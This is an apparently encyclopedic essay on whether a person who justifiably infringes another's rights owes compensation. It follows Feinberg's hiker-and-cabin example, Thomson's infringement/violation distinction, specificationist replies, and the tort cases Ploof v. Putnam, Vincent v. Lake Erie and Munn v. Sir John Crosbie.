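# Compensation owed for justified infringements of rights

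## The hiker, the cabin and the distinction between infringing and violating a right

A justified infringement of a right is an act that goes against another person's right but is not wrong. The usual examples are emergencies in which someone takes or breaks another person's property because a life depends on it. Most people who consider such cases conclude that the taker should afterwards pay for what she took. This is puzzling because people usually owe damages for something they should not have done, whereas the taker did nothing wrong and may even have done what she should. Courts dealt with the problem well before philosophers put it in its present form in the 1970s.

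The standard example comes from *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, a lecture by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977). You are backpacking in high mountain country when an unexpected blizzard puts your life in danger. You come across an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter, that is clearly private property. You smash a window, climb in and huddle in a corner for three days until the storm dies down, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture in the fireplace to keep warm.

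Feinberg expects his audience to judge that the hiker, as later writers call her, was justified in doing all of this, and that she owes the owner compensation for the emptied larder, the broken window and the burnt furniture. He offers no argument for the first judgement and says of the second only that almost everyone would agree. The details of the story make these judgements easier to accept. Nobody forecast the blizzard, so she was not reckless in setting out. The cabin was empty, so she could not have asked permission, and she turned nobody out into the snow. What she destroyed was, presumably, ordinary furniture that the owner can replace. The judgements would be much harder to accept if she had ignored a storm warning, or had found the owner inside with only enough food for one.

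### What the owner has a right to

People use the word "right" for several different things, and the case is hard to state without separating two of them. The distinction comes from a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld published in 1913 and that Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) adapted from law to morality in *The Realm of Rights*. A claim-right is a right that consists in somebody else's duty. The owner has a claim-right against the hiker that she stay out of the cabin exactly when she has a duty to him to stay out, and Hohfeld called such a right and duty correlative. The hiker owes this duty to the owner, not to the sheriff or another hiker, and the owner can release her from it by inviting her in. Owning the cabin does not guarantee that he has the claim-right. If he had rented it to her for the week, he would have no such claim against her.

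A liberty is a much thinner thing. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives, under the older name "privilege", a person has a liberty to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. Anyone may pick up a shell on a beach in this sense. Kramer, in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, adds a useful warning, that being at liberty to do a thing is a matter of permission and does not imply being able to do it. Liberties can also hold towards one person and not another. Towards a stranger skiing past, the hiker has no duty to keep out of the cabin; towards the owner she has. (Feinberg's own usage is a little richer, since he counts a claim-right as a liberty together with the duties it imposes on others. On his definition the owner is free to use the cabin and can also require everyone else to leave it alone.)

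Together, these definitions seem to make the cabin case contradictory. If the owner has a claim-right against the hiker's entering, the hiker has a duty to the owner not to enter, and therefore no liberty, as regards him, to do so. Yet the first judgement was that she may go in. To keep both claims, one must deny that a duty to someone always settles what one ought to do. Thomson denies it, and so does Feinberg, who accepts the consequence that "on occasion one may justifiably fail to discharge one's duty". On their view, the owner's right counts against breaking the window, but the hiker's survival counts for more and so, as philosophers say, overrides the right. An overridden right still exists, just as a reason to stay at home still exists when there is a better reason to go out.

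Specificationists remove the contradiction in another way. They hold that a property right, fully stated, includes an exception for emergencies, so the owner had no claim against the hiker during the blizzard.

### Thomson's two verbs

Feinberg describes the case in terms that come from Thomson (1977), *Self-Defense and Rights*, a lecture she gave at the University of Kansas in April 1976, a year before his. If a man has a right that something be the case, such as that nobody punch him in the nose, anyone who makes it false *infringes* his right. They *violate* it if and only if they also act wrongly, or unjustly, in doing so. Every violation is therefore an infringement, but the definitions leave open whether some infringements are not violations.

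Thomson thinks that a person can infringe a right without acting wrongly, and her example is similar to the cabin. A child will die of protein deficiency unless he gets protein quickly. You keep steaks in a locked freezer on your back porch, but you are away for the weekend and nobody knows where. Thomson breaks into the freezer and takes a steak. In her terms, she has infringed your right, because she did what you had a right that she not do, but she has not violated it, because she did not act wrongly. The same is true of the hiker and the owner of the cabin.

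Thomson uses the distinction to define absoluteness. In her sense, rights are absolute if every infringement of a right is a violation of it, so that infringing one could never be justified. The cabin owner's right is not absolute in this sense. Feinberg adopts her terms but has a different notion of absoluteness. He asks whether anything about the right to life is absolute, given that many people who believe in that right also accept killing in war and in self-defence. For him, an absolute right is one that its holder keeps in all possible circumstances and that always grounds duties for other people. A right could be absolute in this sense but not in Thomson's, because its holder could keep it while someone else was justified in infringing it. Feinberg thinks this can happen even with the right to life, and gives the example of a child whom an aggressor has tied to the front of a tank.

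He is not entirely consistent on this point. Earlier in the lecture he writes that an absolute right must always take precedence over conflicting rights of other kinds, which would mean that no one could justifiably infringe it. When he discusses the cabin, he drops this requirement and asks only that the right persist. A right can persist without always taking precedence, and the hiker's debt depends on its persistence.

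Ordinary English does not distinguish between infringing and violating a right, and neither do many philosophers. Thomson encounters this ambiguity in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) when she discusses the libertarian Robert Nozick's claim that nobody may violate another person's rights in pursuit of a goal. She suspects that he means "infringe", which would make the ban drastic and forbid the hiker to enter the cabin. If he means "violate" in her sense, the ban is trivial, because it forbids only infringements that are already wrong. The word "wrong" causes similar trouble. Some writers say that whoever infringes a person's claim-right wrongs him, and Feinberg speaks of a "justified injustice", though he maintains that the hiker's act was not wrong, all things considered.

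### Justified acts and excused acts

A quick solution to the puzzle is to say that the hiker acted wrongly but that nobody should blame her. She would then owe compensation for the ordinary reason that people must pay for damage they wrongfully cause, and an excuse need not remove that obligation.

Justifications and excuses are alike in that both clear the agent, whereas diplomatic immunity only shields him. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that it has proved hard to agree on how they differ. Roughly, a justified agent did nothing wrong, while an excused agent did something wrong but is not to blame for it. Thomson considers the objection through a third break-in. A child will die without a certain drug, the only supply within reach is in a locked box on your porch, and you are out of town. Is taking the drug wrong but excusable?

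She has two replies. In the first, she tentatively proposes a test, on which an act is a wrongful but excusable infringement only if the agent ought not to have done it. A bystander who told the rescuers "You ought not go ahead" would be saying something false, so their act was not wrongful. Her second reply seems to me stronger when applied to the hiker, because in it she asks what the excuse is supposed to be.

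An excuse needs a ground, such as provocation, not being fully aware of what one was doing, or being too frantic with worry to think. Thomson's rescuers have none of these. The child is not theirs, and they can act calmly after weighing everything relevant. The hiker may be frightened, but her fear is not why she is blameless. She could calmly conclude that she will die outside, and a clear-headed companion would advise her to break the window.

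### Compensation, thanks and charity

Compensation is a transfer that one person owes another to make good a loss. Feinberg distinguishes it from other things the hiker might give the cabin's owner. She might fittingly thank him and express regret for the damage. If she had infringed no right of his, he might still be a proper object of her "sympathy or patronage or charity", but Feinberg insists that these are quite different from compensation. He likens what she owes to the repayment of a debt or the return of something borrowed. Unlike someone who gives to charity, a debtor does not decide whether to give or how much, and she does her creditor no favour by paying, though he can release her from the debt. Thomson notes that the owner of the drug may tell the rescuers that he will bear the cost himself, but they must at least offer to pay.

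The comparison with borrowing is inexact because a borrower has the lender's permission and has usually promised to return the thing, whereas the hiker did not ask permission or promise anything. Feinberg calls the cabin's owner the hiker's "unknown benefactor", though she took what she used without his giving it to her.

There is less agreement about regret and apology. Thomson, writing about people who cannot keep two incompatible promises, argues that someone who has made good the loss has nothing left to regret except the expense, and that remorse and guilt are appropriate only where there was fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a starving man rightfully eats a pie cooling on your window sill, and should then apologise and compensate you if he can. Philippa Foot took the opposite view about a missed appointment. If she misses it through no fault of her own,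 because she stopped to help an accident victim, she will say she is sorry, meaning that she regrets it, but she does not apologise or owe restitution. Thomson found this "remarkably cavalier", and asked whether Foot could believe that she may make others pay the full costs of her altruism. Thomson also allowed that a missed appointment usually causes only inconvenience, for which it is hard to imagine what restitution would be. Foot's example is therefore weak evidence about the cabin, whose owner is left with a broken window and no chairs.

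Punishment is easier to separate from compensation. Thomson points out that some breaches of legal duty warrant criminal penalties, which are appropriate only where there was fault, while others warrant only liability to pay, which may arise without fault. Nobody proposes to fine or scold the hiker. She pays the owner because he lost something, and the size of his loss affects the amount.

### The compensation thesis

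Many theorists of rights draw a general principle, the compensation thesis, from the judgement about the cabin. Jesse Spafford (2025) states and rejects this principle in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*. Suppose that C has a claim-right against A's doing something, and that A does it anyway, imposing a cost on C. According to the thesis, A thereby acquires a unique duty to compensate C, at least partially, for that cost.

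"Unique" means that no one else acquires a similar duty to compensate C for the loss. The hiker has to pay for the window, but the owner's neighbours, the other hikers on the mountain and the public at large do not, even if some of them are richer than she is. They might have general reasons to help the owner, but they would have the same reasons if the blizzard had broken the window. Most of the controversy is about uniqueness, because a person could agree that the owner should not bear the whole loss and still deny that the hiker in particular must cover it.

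"At least partially" leaves the amount open. Thomson writes that the rescuers must pay "some, if not all" of the cost. In that article she avoids the word "compensation" because she sees the payment as a way of sharing the burden of saving the child. The thesis also applies only when there is a cost. Thomson imagines a man who drives his sick child to hospital across a corner of someone's meadow without harming it. She thinks he owes nothing, though he would do well to tell the owner afterwards. If he has to drive over plantings the owner depends on for a living, she thinks he should pay for at least some of the damage.

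As worded, the thesis covers unjustified acts as well as justified ones, so it applies to the burglar as well as the hiker. Few people would dispute it for the burglar. Spafford counts Feinberg among those who accept the thesis and Thomson among those who accept it with exceptions. Thomson's discussion of broken promises mentions several exceptions, including losses that no reasonable person could have expected and losses that nothing can make up for, such as a death.

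The story leaves open several questions about the hiker's debt. Feinberg and Thomson treat the debt as a sign that she infringed a right, but she might owe the money for some other reason, such as having gained by the owner's loss. Even if the right does explain the debt, it is not obvious why a right that was outweighed in January should require her to pay in April, when she did nothing wrong. Since nobody caused the blizzard, it is also not obvious that she alone should pay, or that she should pay the full amount. She also kept a fire going in the wooden cabin for three days. If the cabin had burned down, she would presumably owe the owner for it. Whether she owes him anything for the risk, even though it did not burn down, is a further question.

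## Does the debt show that a right was infringed?

Feinberg uses the hiker's debt as evidence about the owner's right. If she had infringed no right of the owner's, Feinberg argues, "one could hardly have a duty to compensate him". He gives the argument in a few lines, and it is easier to examine with the steps written out:

1. The hiker acts permissibly when she breaks into the cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture.
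2. She owes the owner compensation for what he lost.
3. She could owe him compensation only if she infringed a right of his.
4. So she infringed a right of his, and did so permissibly.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Hardly anyone rejects the first, since that would imply that the hiker should freeze. Spafford rejects the second because he thinks that a blameless infringer has no special duty to pay. Most opponents accept the first two and reject the third, that only an infringed right could give rise to the debt. Feinberg says very little in favour of this third premise, and his comparison between the hiker's debt and the return of something borrowed counts against it. Someone who borrows a ladder with the owner's permission has to return it, even though borrowing it infringed nobody's right.

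According to premise 3, a debt is owed only if a right was infringed. This is easy to confuse with its converse, the compensation thesis, according to which infringing a right creates a debt. Neither implies the other, just as the fact that only ticket-holders win the lottery does not imply that every ticket-holder wins. Feinberg relies on both. A page after the cabin example, he remarks that we acknowledge no duty to compensate the heirs of an aggressor killed in self-defence, and he offers this as a sign that the aggressor's right to life did not extend to such a case. Inferring from the absence of a debt that no right was infringed works only if infringing a right and causing a loss always creates a debt.

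In the cabin case, it makes sense to start from the debt, because people are surer that the hiker should pay than they are about the exact limits of property rights. In a less familiar case, where someone exposes you to a danger that never materialises, it may be much clearer that you had a right against this than that she owes you anything. Feinberg's argument infers the right from the debt, so it would not establish a debt there even if all its premises were true.

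### Rights with exceptions

Someone who accepts the debt might still deny that a right was infringed, because the case seems to contain a contradiction. If the owner's right gives everyone else a duty to stay out, and that duty makes entry impermissible, then the hiker may not go in, yet she is permitted to. To remove the contradiction, Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, replaces the owner's exclusive right with a narrower one that allows for emergencies.

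Shafer-Landau complains that defenders of permissible infringement have never said which step they reject. This is a little unfair to Feinberg, who says that one may sometimes justifiably fail to discharge a duty. He therefore rejects the step from having a duty to its being impermissible not to perform it. Shafer-Landau's real objection is that nobody can reject that step, because having a full-fledged duty to do something is the same as being forbidden not to do it. If so, Feinberg has misused the word "duty", but Thomson can describe the case without using it that way. She treats a claim against someone as a constraint on that person's behaviour. The person ought to do what the constraint requires if other things are equal, which they are not in a blizzard.

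Specificationists can build the exception into the right in two ways, which Thomson calls the Internal-Condition Reply and the External-Condition Reply. She introduces them for promises, but they also apply to property. On the internal version, the exception is part of the right's content. The owner has a right that people stay out unless they need the cabin to survive, and the hiker respects this right when she climbs through the window. On the external version, the right is simply that people stay out, but the owner has it against a given person only when that person ought to stay out. He has no such right against the hiker during the storm, and he gets it back when the weather clears.

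An obvious objection to the external version is that the owner bought the cabin lawfully and has done nothing wrong, so he should not lose a right because a stranger is in trouble on his mountain. Shafer-Landau avoids this objection by putting the exceptions in the content of the right. The owner then loses nothing, since his right was always narrower than he may have supposed. Shafer-Landau gives the same answer in a harder case, in which a train is heading for five people and the conductor can turn it towards one. If turning the train is permissible, he says, all six still have the same right to life with the same exceptions, and one of them has the bad luck to be standing where an exception applies. He compares two people who both have a right not to be killed unless they threaten someone's life. Only the one who draws a pistol and takes aim may be killed. But the gunman chose to take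 aim, whereas the person on the track and the owner of the cabin made no such choice. The comparison shows that people with equal rights can have unequal protection, but it does not make it easier to accept that luck alone can produce the difference.

Another, older view, which Feinberg takes from the philosopher William Frankena, is that the owner had only a *prima facie* right. On this view a person always has a presumptive right to his property, which becomes an actual right if nothing more stringent conflicts with it. Something more stringent did conflict with it during the blizzard, so the hiker overrode a presumption and infringed no actual right. Phillip Montague, who holds this view, thinks it explains better than specificationism why the hiker should feel regret or compensate the owner. The presumption still existed when it was overridden, so it can explain these responses, whereas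 a right that never covered the case seems unable to explain them.

Thomson thinks that philosophers needed the term "prima facie right" only because they had already assumed that real rights are absolute. She invites anyone who likes the term to pencil in "pf" wherever she writes "right". If that substitution does no damage, her disagreement with Montague is mostly about words. Both believe that the owner had something that counted against the break-in, and that it remained during the storm but was outweighed. Her disagreement with Shafer-Landau is more substantial, though perhaps less so than it first looks, because he too allows that considerations left out of a right's content can still have moral weight.

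### Debts without infringements

Shafer-Landau grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the hiker owes compensation. But he thinks she infringed no right, so he has to reject premise 3. He argues that its defenders have not justified it, because showing that only an infringement could explain the debt requires ruling out the other explanations, and nobody has tried to do that.

One of his counterexamples is a petrol station. A driver who fills her tank must pay the station's owner, though she infringes none of his rights by filling it. This is a poor parallel. She owes the price of the petrol because she agreed to buy it. An insurance policy is a better counterexample. If the cabin's owner had insured it, his insurer would owe him money for the burnt chairs, even though the insurer did nothing to them. This money would be compensation in the ordinary sense of a payment to make good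 a loss.

Feinberg can repair the premise by restricting it: when one person damages another's property, and they had no prior agreement about it, she owes him compensation only if she infringed a right of his. The ladder, the petrol and the insurance policy are then irrelevant. There is also some reason to accept the restricted premise. Someone who opens a better bakery across the street may cost the old baker far more than a window and some chairs, yet she owes him nothing, so causing a loss is evidently not enough to create a debt. A natural explanation is that the baker had no right to his customers, while the owner of the cabin had a right to his furniture.

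A specificationist can explain the debt without appealing to an infringed right, by saying that the hiker, unlike the new baker, used up things that belonged to somebody else. This explanation relies on ownership but does not require that the owner had a right, during the blizzard, that she leave his things alone.

Shafer-Landau mentions a utilitarian explanation without endorsing it. On this explanation, people should have to pay because a policy of letting them take what they need without asking or paying would have very bad consequences. One could add that owners of mountain cabins might stop leaving food in them. But this only gives a reason for owners to receive money and for takers to part with it. Further argument is needed to show that this hiker owes a debt to this owner, and that the owner can cancel it. A public fund that charged hikers a fee and paid owners might produce the same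 incentives.

A more exact alternative appears in *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010), which rejects the idea that duties to compensate derive from intrusions on rights or from breaches of a duty not to harm. It derives them instead from a "wide-scope" duty not to harm or to compensate for harm done. The scope is wide because the duty covers the whole alternative. Write H for "she harms him", C for "she compensates him" and O for "she has a duty to make it the case that". The duty is then

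O(not-H or C),

and she can fulfil it in either of two ways. If she leaves the cabin alone, not-H is true and she has done all that this duty requires. Once she has burnt the chairs, not-H is false for good, and she can fulfil the duty only by making C true. So in April she must pay. But she has not breached this duty at any point, since she could still fulfil it when she broke the window and she does fulfil it when she pays.

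If there is such a duty, premise 3 is false even in its restricted form. Thomson had already considered a very similar claim, that a person either perform or compensate, and rejected it as too lenient. Someone who has made a promise may not treat payment as just another way of keeping it. Likewise, a burglar who leaves a cheque for the full value of the furniture has fulfilled the wide-scope duty but has still acted wrongly.

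One possible answer is to add a second duty, not to damage other people's things, with an exception for emergencies. Both the burglar and the hiker are subject to the wide-scope duty, but only the burglar breaches the second one. Thomson concedes that such a combination is possible, but she objects that people wanted rights to be absolute because this was supposed to make the theory simple.

### A right not to have the cabin used without payment

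Gerald Gaus has proposed something close to this in the language of rights. Frederick reports the proposal and argues against it in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3*. According to Gaus, in an emergency the owner's right that the hiker not raid his cabin turns into a "liability-right", a right that she not raid it without paying him compensation. She infringes this right only if she does not pay. Burglars are not a problem for this proposal, because ordinary property rights turn into liability-rights only in special circumstances. The debt also needs no separate explanation, because compensation is part of what the owner has a right to.

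Frederick objects that this misdescribes what happened. As he sees it, the hiker wrongs the owner by breaking in, even though she may do so, and later puts things right. On Gaus's account, she performs two acts, raiding and paying, and never wrongs him. Frederick also thinks that during the months before she pays, the owner should think that the hiker has done him a wrong she has yet to repair. If the owner has only a liability-right, he cannot tell whether anyone has wronged him until he finds out whether she will pay.

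Mark Friedman, replying to Frederick, asks what the wrong is if the hiker gets in touch, offers a thousand dollars, and the owner is delighted with the bargain. Frederick answers that the owner was wronged until the hiker paid, and admits that the two theories can agree completely about which acts are permissible. The theories therefore disagree about whether a permissible act can wrong someone. Frederick thinks ordinary moral thought includes the idea that it can. A specificationist who does not share that idea will take Frederick's objection as a restatement of his own view. The waiting period is more awkward for Gaus, since it is odd for an event in April to determine whether the hiker infringed a right in January. But he could say that she infringes the liability-right in April, by not paying when she should.

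The liability-right has to become more complicated as the cases do. According to Frederick, Christopher Wellman says that the owner has a "compensation right" in place of his ordinary property right. If the hiker is too poor to pay, the owner has a "latent" compensation right, which requires her to pay if she is ever able to. Frederick expects that if she ought to apologise as well, Wellman will give the owner a right to that too. He compares these additions to the epicycles that Aristotelian astronomers added to the planets' circular orbits each time someone made better observations. Each epicycle explained only the observation that had prompted it. If rights can be permissibly infringed, no new kind of right is necessary, because the hiker pays for the same reason as anyone else who infringes a right.

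Friedman did not think the additions were ad hoc. He said that the specificationist starts from the single idea that a person who acts permissibly cannot infringe anyone's rights, and works out what it implies in each case. This seems a fair reply to the comparison with epicycles. It also exposes the specificationist to an objection Thomson had made in the 1970s, which Frederick turned to next.

### Do specified rights explain anything?

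We want to be able to say that the hiker may not do something *because* the owner has a right that she not do it. Thomson objects that the owner's right cannot explain why anything is permissible or impermissible if we have to settle what everyone may and may not do before we can discover what he has a right to. In *The Realm of Rights* she repeats the objection against both versions of specificationism, which in her view reverse the order of explanation.

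Feinberg similarly worried that a full statement of the right to life, with all its exceptions, would be as long as a book, and that people who agree that the right exists would split into "a hundred quarreling sects" over what the book should contain. So if our rights are the fully specified ones, we do not know which rights we have.

Shafer-Landau has a good answer to Feinberg. A person can know most of what a right includes without knowing all of it. Owners can know that strangers may not hold parties in their cabins, even while they argue about whether a stranger may take shelter there in a blizzard. Also, no one has shown that a right can exist only if someone could write it out in full.

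His answer to Thomson is that the exceptions may be few and general. One example is the principle that nobody may use another's building without consent except to escape a serious threat to life. Anyone can apply this to a new case by looking at the facts, without first deciding whether the entry is permissible, and the principle and the facts together then explain the verdict. A hard case may force someone to revise the principle, but this happens with every sort of moral principle. The exception presumably came from weighing the owner's interests against the needs of people in danger. But Thomson has to do the same weighing to decide when a right may be infringed, so if weighing first makes the specificationist's rights useless as explanations, it must make hers useless too.

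Shafer-Landau then turns the objection against those who raise it. On Thomson's view, we cannot infer whether the hiker may enter from the owner's right that she stay out, because that right may be overridden. We could infer it from a specificationist's account of what the owner has a right to. That is only a small advantage, because the specificationist must first work out whether the hiker may enter, a question Thomson leaves for later. The objection from explanation does not favour either side, and people who press it against specificationism tend to forget that rights, as they understand them, do not settle what to do.

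An overridden right can also seem empty because the owner may not keep the hiker out. If he were at home and bolted the door, he would be leaving her to die, and Frederick concludes that he would then owe her an apology. Since the right neither makes her entry wrong nor entitles him to prevent it, one might doubt that it is a right at all. Thomson answers this doubt in her chapter on enforcing claims. She imagines that her neighbour keeps a pink plastic flamingo on his lawn, and that she cannot stand it and sets out to smash it with a sledgehammer. He can stop her only by shooting her in the foot, which he may not do, but he obviously still has a right that she not smash it. In another version he could stop her by shouting, but the shout would startle a man balanced at the edge of a cliff. He must let her smash the flamingo in this case too, and he still has his right.

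These examples show that a person can have a right that he may not enforce, but they do not establish what Thomson needs for the cabin. The flamingo smasher is acting wrongly, which gives us an independent reason to think that she is infringing a right. The hiker is not acting wrongly, so the main evidence that the owner still has his right is what she must do for him before or after she breaks in.

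### The argument from simplicity

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson claims that an infringement is the simplest explanation of the debt, though not the only possible one, and she supports this with more evidence than Feinberg had. Her main example is a manufacturer who has contracted to deliver a hundred widgets to company C on Friday and another hundred to company D. Through no fault of the manufacturer's, a supplier fails and there will be only a hundred widgets in all. C would lose $1,000 without its widgets, and D would lose $800.

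Thomson thinks the manufacturer must warn both companies and try to buy a release from one. If there is no time for this, he may deliver to C, but he must absorb at least part of D's loss. On the specificationist's account, at most one company ever had a claim to the widgets, namely the one he ought to supply. It is then hard to see why he should need a release from the other company or owe it anything. Both the need for a release and the debt make sense if both companies had claims.

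So we need to explain both the need to ask beforehand and the need to pay afterwards. The hiker could not ask, but if she had found a telephone number on the door and had a working phone, most people would think she should call. A specificationist can offer other reasons for calling. The owner might know that the chimney is blocked, or might prefer her to burn the old pallets behind the shed. Frederick believes that she may go in even if the owner refuses, which suggests that the call is not quite a request for release. Still, it would be strange for her to call only for information about the chimney, and Thomson's explanation is more natural.

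The example is weaker, though, when applied to the cabin. Thomson says the manufacturer must look after D because anyone who makes a promise invites another person to rely on it, and so takes on a responsibility to see that that person does not lose by relying on it. She calls promising a "liability-shouldering" device. The hiker, however, has not invited the owner to rely on anything. When she discusses property, Thomson asks instead why the full cost of meeting one person's need should fall on another. That is a question about fairness, and someone could answer that the person who gained should pay, without mentioning an infringed right.

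Thomson also lists reasons why someone who has infringed a right might not have to pay compensation. The loss may be one that nobody could have foreseen or that nothing can make good. The victim may be able to absorb it much more easily than the person who caused it, or the two may have reason to share it. Public or private insurance may shift the cost elsewhere. In some cases, though not all, the infringer's lack of fault may be a reason for the victim or someone else to bear the cost. Thomson writes that compensating is "an act like any other", and many things bear on whether a person has to do it.

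Shafer-Landau argues that if an infringement does not always produce a debt, infringement theorists must appeal to something else to explain why some infringements do, and specificationists can appeal to the same thing. His example is a man who runs across a stranger's lawn to save a child from drowning next door. If rights can be permissibly infringed, this man has infringed one, and he surely owes no compensation.

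Shafer-Landau's lawn example is weaker than he thinks, because the lawn is unharmed and there is nothing to compensate for. An infringement theorist can reasonably say that infringements create debts only when they cause losses. Thomson's longer list of exceptions supports him better, since they apply even when there is a real loss. But they do not show that infringement plays no part in explaining the debt. Striking a match can explain a fire even though matches do not light in the rain. Shafer-Landau needs to show that the other conditions produce the debt on their own. Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* also criticises his case against Thomson, and Botterell's *In Defence of Infringement* (2008) defends the category of infringement against critics who think that none of Thomson's arguments for it succeeds.

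### Does the old duty continue?

Neither side has yet explained why a consideration that was outweighed in January should require anything of the hiker in April. Infringement theorists say that infringing a right creates a debt, but this only restates the connection. The legal philosophers John Gardner and Joseph Raz developed an account that explains it, which Gardner called the continuity thesis, mainly with wrongdoing in mind. When someone does not do what she had reason to do, the reason does not disappear just because the moment has passed. If she can no longer do exactly what it supported, she should do the next best thing.

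On this account, the hiker had a reason not to burn the cabin's chairs, because they were the owner's and he would want them in the spring, but her survival mattered more. When the storm ends, her life is no longer in danger, so nothing now outweighs the owner's interest in having chairs. She cannot restore the old ones, but buying new ones comes closest to what she had reason to do all along. The account also explains why she must pay and the neighbours need not, since they too had reason not to burn the furniture and did not burn it.

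What the account implies about premise 3 depends on what continues. If the duty continues, so that in April the hiker is belatedly performing the duty she had in January, then she had a duty to the owner during the storm, he had the corresponding right, and Feinberg is correct. But it is a strain to call buying chairs a way of performing a duty not to burn them. One might say instead that the owner's right continues and grounds different duties at different times, first a duty to leave his furniture alone and later a duty to replace it. This is less strained, and it also implies that he had a right that she infringed.

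But perhaps only the reasons continue, and not the right. The owner's interest in his furniture, which counted against burning it in January, counts in favour of replacing it in April. Shafer-Landau, a specificationist, insists that the considerations that help fix a right's limits do not disappear when others outweigh them, and that they can explain the moral costs that remain. A specificationist can therefore accept a continuity account of the debt while denying that the owner had any right against the hiker during the blizzard.

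That is the most serious difficulty for premise 3, since it does not rely on odd cases or invented rights. The infringement theorist can reply that only some reasons can create a debt. The hiker also had reasons not to burn the furniture that had nothing to do with the owner, such as the smoke or the beauty of an old chair, and she owes nobody anything for acting against them. The owner can insist on the debt or waive it, so it must come from a reason that was also his to insist on or waive. A reason that is owed to a particular person and can be outweighed is more or less what Thomson means by a claim. If the specificationist accepts such reasons but reserves the word "right" for those that are not outweighed, the remaining disagreement may be about little more than the word.

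### If the premise is only probable

Feinberg's argument can support its conclusion even if its premises are uncertain. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.95, the second 0.9 and the third 0.7. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.45. So she should give a probability of at least 0.55 to the conclusion that the hiker permissibly infringed a right. If her confidence in the third premise fell to 0.5, that minimum would fall to 0.35. She may have other grounds for the conclusion, but these figures show how much the argument depends on the third premise, which Feinberg barely defends.

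One can also treat the debt as evidence, which is closer to what Thomson does. Let I be the hypothesis that the hiker infringed a right, N the hypothesis that she did not, and D the fact that she owes compensation. By Bayes' theorem,

P(I | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | I) / P(D | N)] × [P(I) / P(N)].

The hiker's debt is evidence that she infringed a right to the extent that the debt is more likely if she did than if she did not. Someone who starts with even odds, and who gives the debt a probability of 0.9 if she infringed a right and 0.3 if she did not, should end with odds of three to one that she did. Thomson's exceptions generally lower the 0.9, but hardly at all in the cabin case, where the loss was foreseeable and replaceable and the hiker can presumably afford to pay for it.

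The second figure is in dispute. Gaus can say that the debt is just as likely on his view as on Thomson's, because he includes payment in the content of the right, and so the debt no longer favours her view. But N covers many views, including some on which the hiker owes nothing, so Gaus's version can have only part of the probability that N had before we considered the debt. How large a part depends on whether a right that changes its content in emergencies is natural to believe in or, as Frederick thinks, another epicycle.

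## What the law awards after a justified taking

Judges have to decide claims for damaged docks and wrecked houses even though philosophers disagree about what the owner had a right to. American courts have mostly held, as Feinberg's audience would, that a person who justifiably damages someone else's property owes compensation, but English courts have not. Governments often owe nothing for damage that a private person would have to pay for.

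### Two docks

In 1904 Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his family when a storm threatened to sink the boat they lived on. He tied up at Henry Putnam's dock on Birch Island. Putnam's caretaker untied the boat, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908) the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the mooring, which would otherwise have been a trespass, and that Putnam could be liable for what his caretaker did. Ploof won $650 at the trial that followed.

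By the same reasoning, the owner of the cabin may not turn the hiker out into the blizzard. But Ploof's boat had not harmed the dock, so the Vermont judges did not have to decide whether he would have owed anything if it had. That question came before the Minnesota Supreme Court two years later, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). The steamship Reynolds was unloading at Vincent's dock when an unusually violent storm made it dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they chafed or broke. Wind and waves threw it against the dock, causing about $500 in damage.

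Vincent argued that the captain had been negligent in staying. The court disagreed, since casting off would have been highly imprudent, but made the shipping company pay anyway. Justice O'Brien reasoned that the crew had deliberately held the ship where she would damage the dock, and had "thus preserved the ship at the expense of the dock" (quoted in Sussmann, *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*, 1967). If the storm had flung a disabled ship against the dock, her owner would have owed nothing. The case also differed from one in which the dock itself was the source of the danger. O'Brien compared it to one in which the crew took a valuable cable lying on the dock and used it to moor the ship more securely. He thought the cable's owner could clearly recover its value, however justified the crew were, and that the same was true of the dock.

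Judge Lewis, dissenting, said that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to moor there takes the risk that a storm will catch a boat there and that the boat will do damage without anyone being careless. He thought replacing the ropes made no difference. He has a point. If the original ropes had been strong enough, the crew could have saved the ship and damaged the dock without touching them, and it would be strange if the company's liability depended on how strong its ropes were. O'Brien could reply that liability depends on the captain's decision to stay, whether or not the crew had to replace any ropes.

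Lewis's main argument does not apply to the hiker. Vincent ran his dock as a business and presumably could have charged ships for the risk, whereas the cabin's owner had no dealings with hikers. Someone could therefore agree with Lewis about the dock and still think that the hiker must pay.

In 1926 the Harvard law professor Francis Bohlen called the American position "incomplete privilege". When a person enters another's property to save life or property, the owner may not resist her and cannot sue over an entry that does no harm. Her privilege is incomplete because she must pay for any material damage. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted this rule in its *Restatement of Torts*. One of its illustrations is very close to Thomson's case of the locked box. A pharmacist has the only available supply of a medicine that a man needs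 to stay alive, and refuses to sell it to him. The man may take it, but he is liable for its value.

### Canada and England

In *Munn & Co. v. The Sir John Crosbie* (1967), a Canadian court faced almost the same facts as in Vincent and reached the opposite result. The ship had been unloading coal at Munn's wharf in Harbour Grace, Newfoundland, when a hurricane-force wind crushed her against it. The parties agreed that repairs would cost $6,500. The trial judge found that the captain had been prudent to stay, and dismissed the claim. The editors of the *Dominion Law Reports* printed a note with the decision calling the American solution "both sound and just". Munn's lawyers, who had not mentioned Vincent at trial, apparently learned of it from this note, and Munn then relied on it in an appeal.

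The Exchequer Court dismissed the appeal. It said the crew in Vincent had deliberately let the dock be damaged to save their ship. Munn had neither alleged nor proved this about the Sir John Crosbie, and the court held that it was too late to do so on appeal. The judges added that, if they had to choose, they would be inclined to agree with the dissenters in Vincent.

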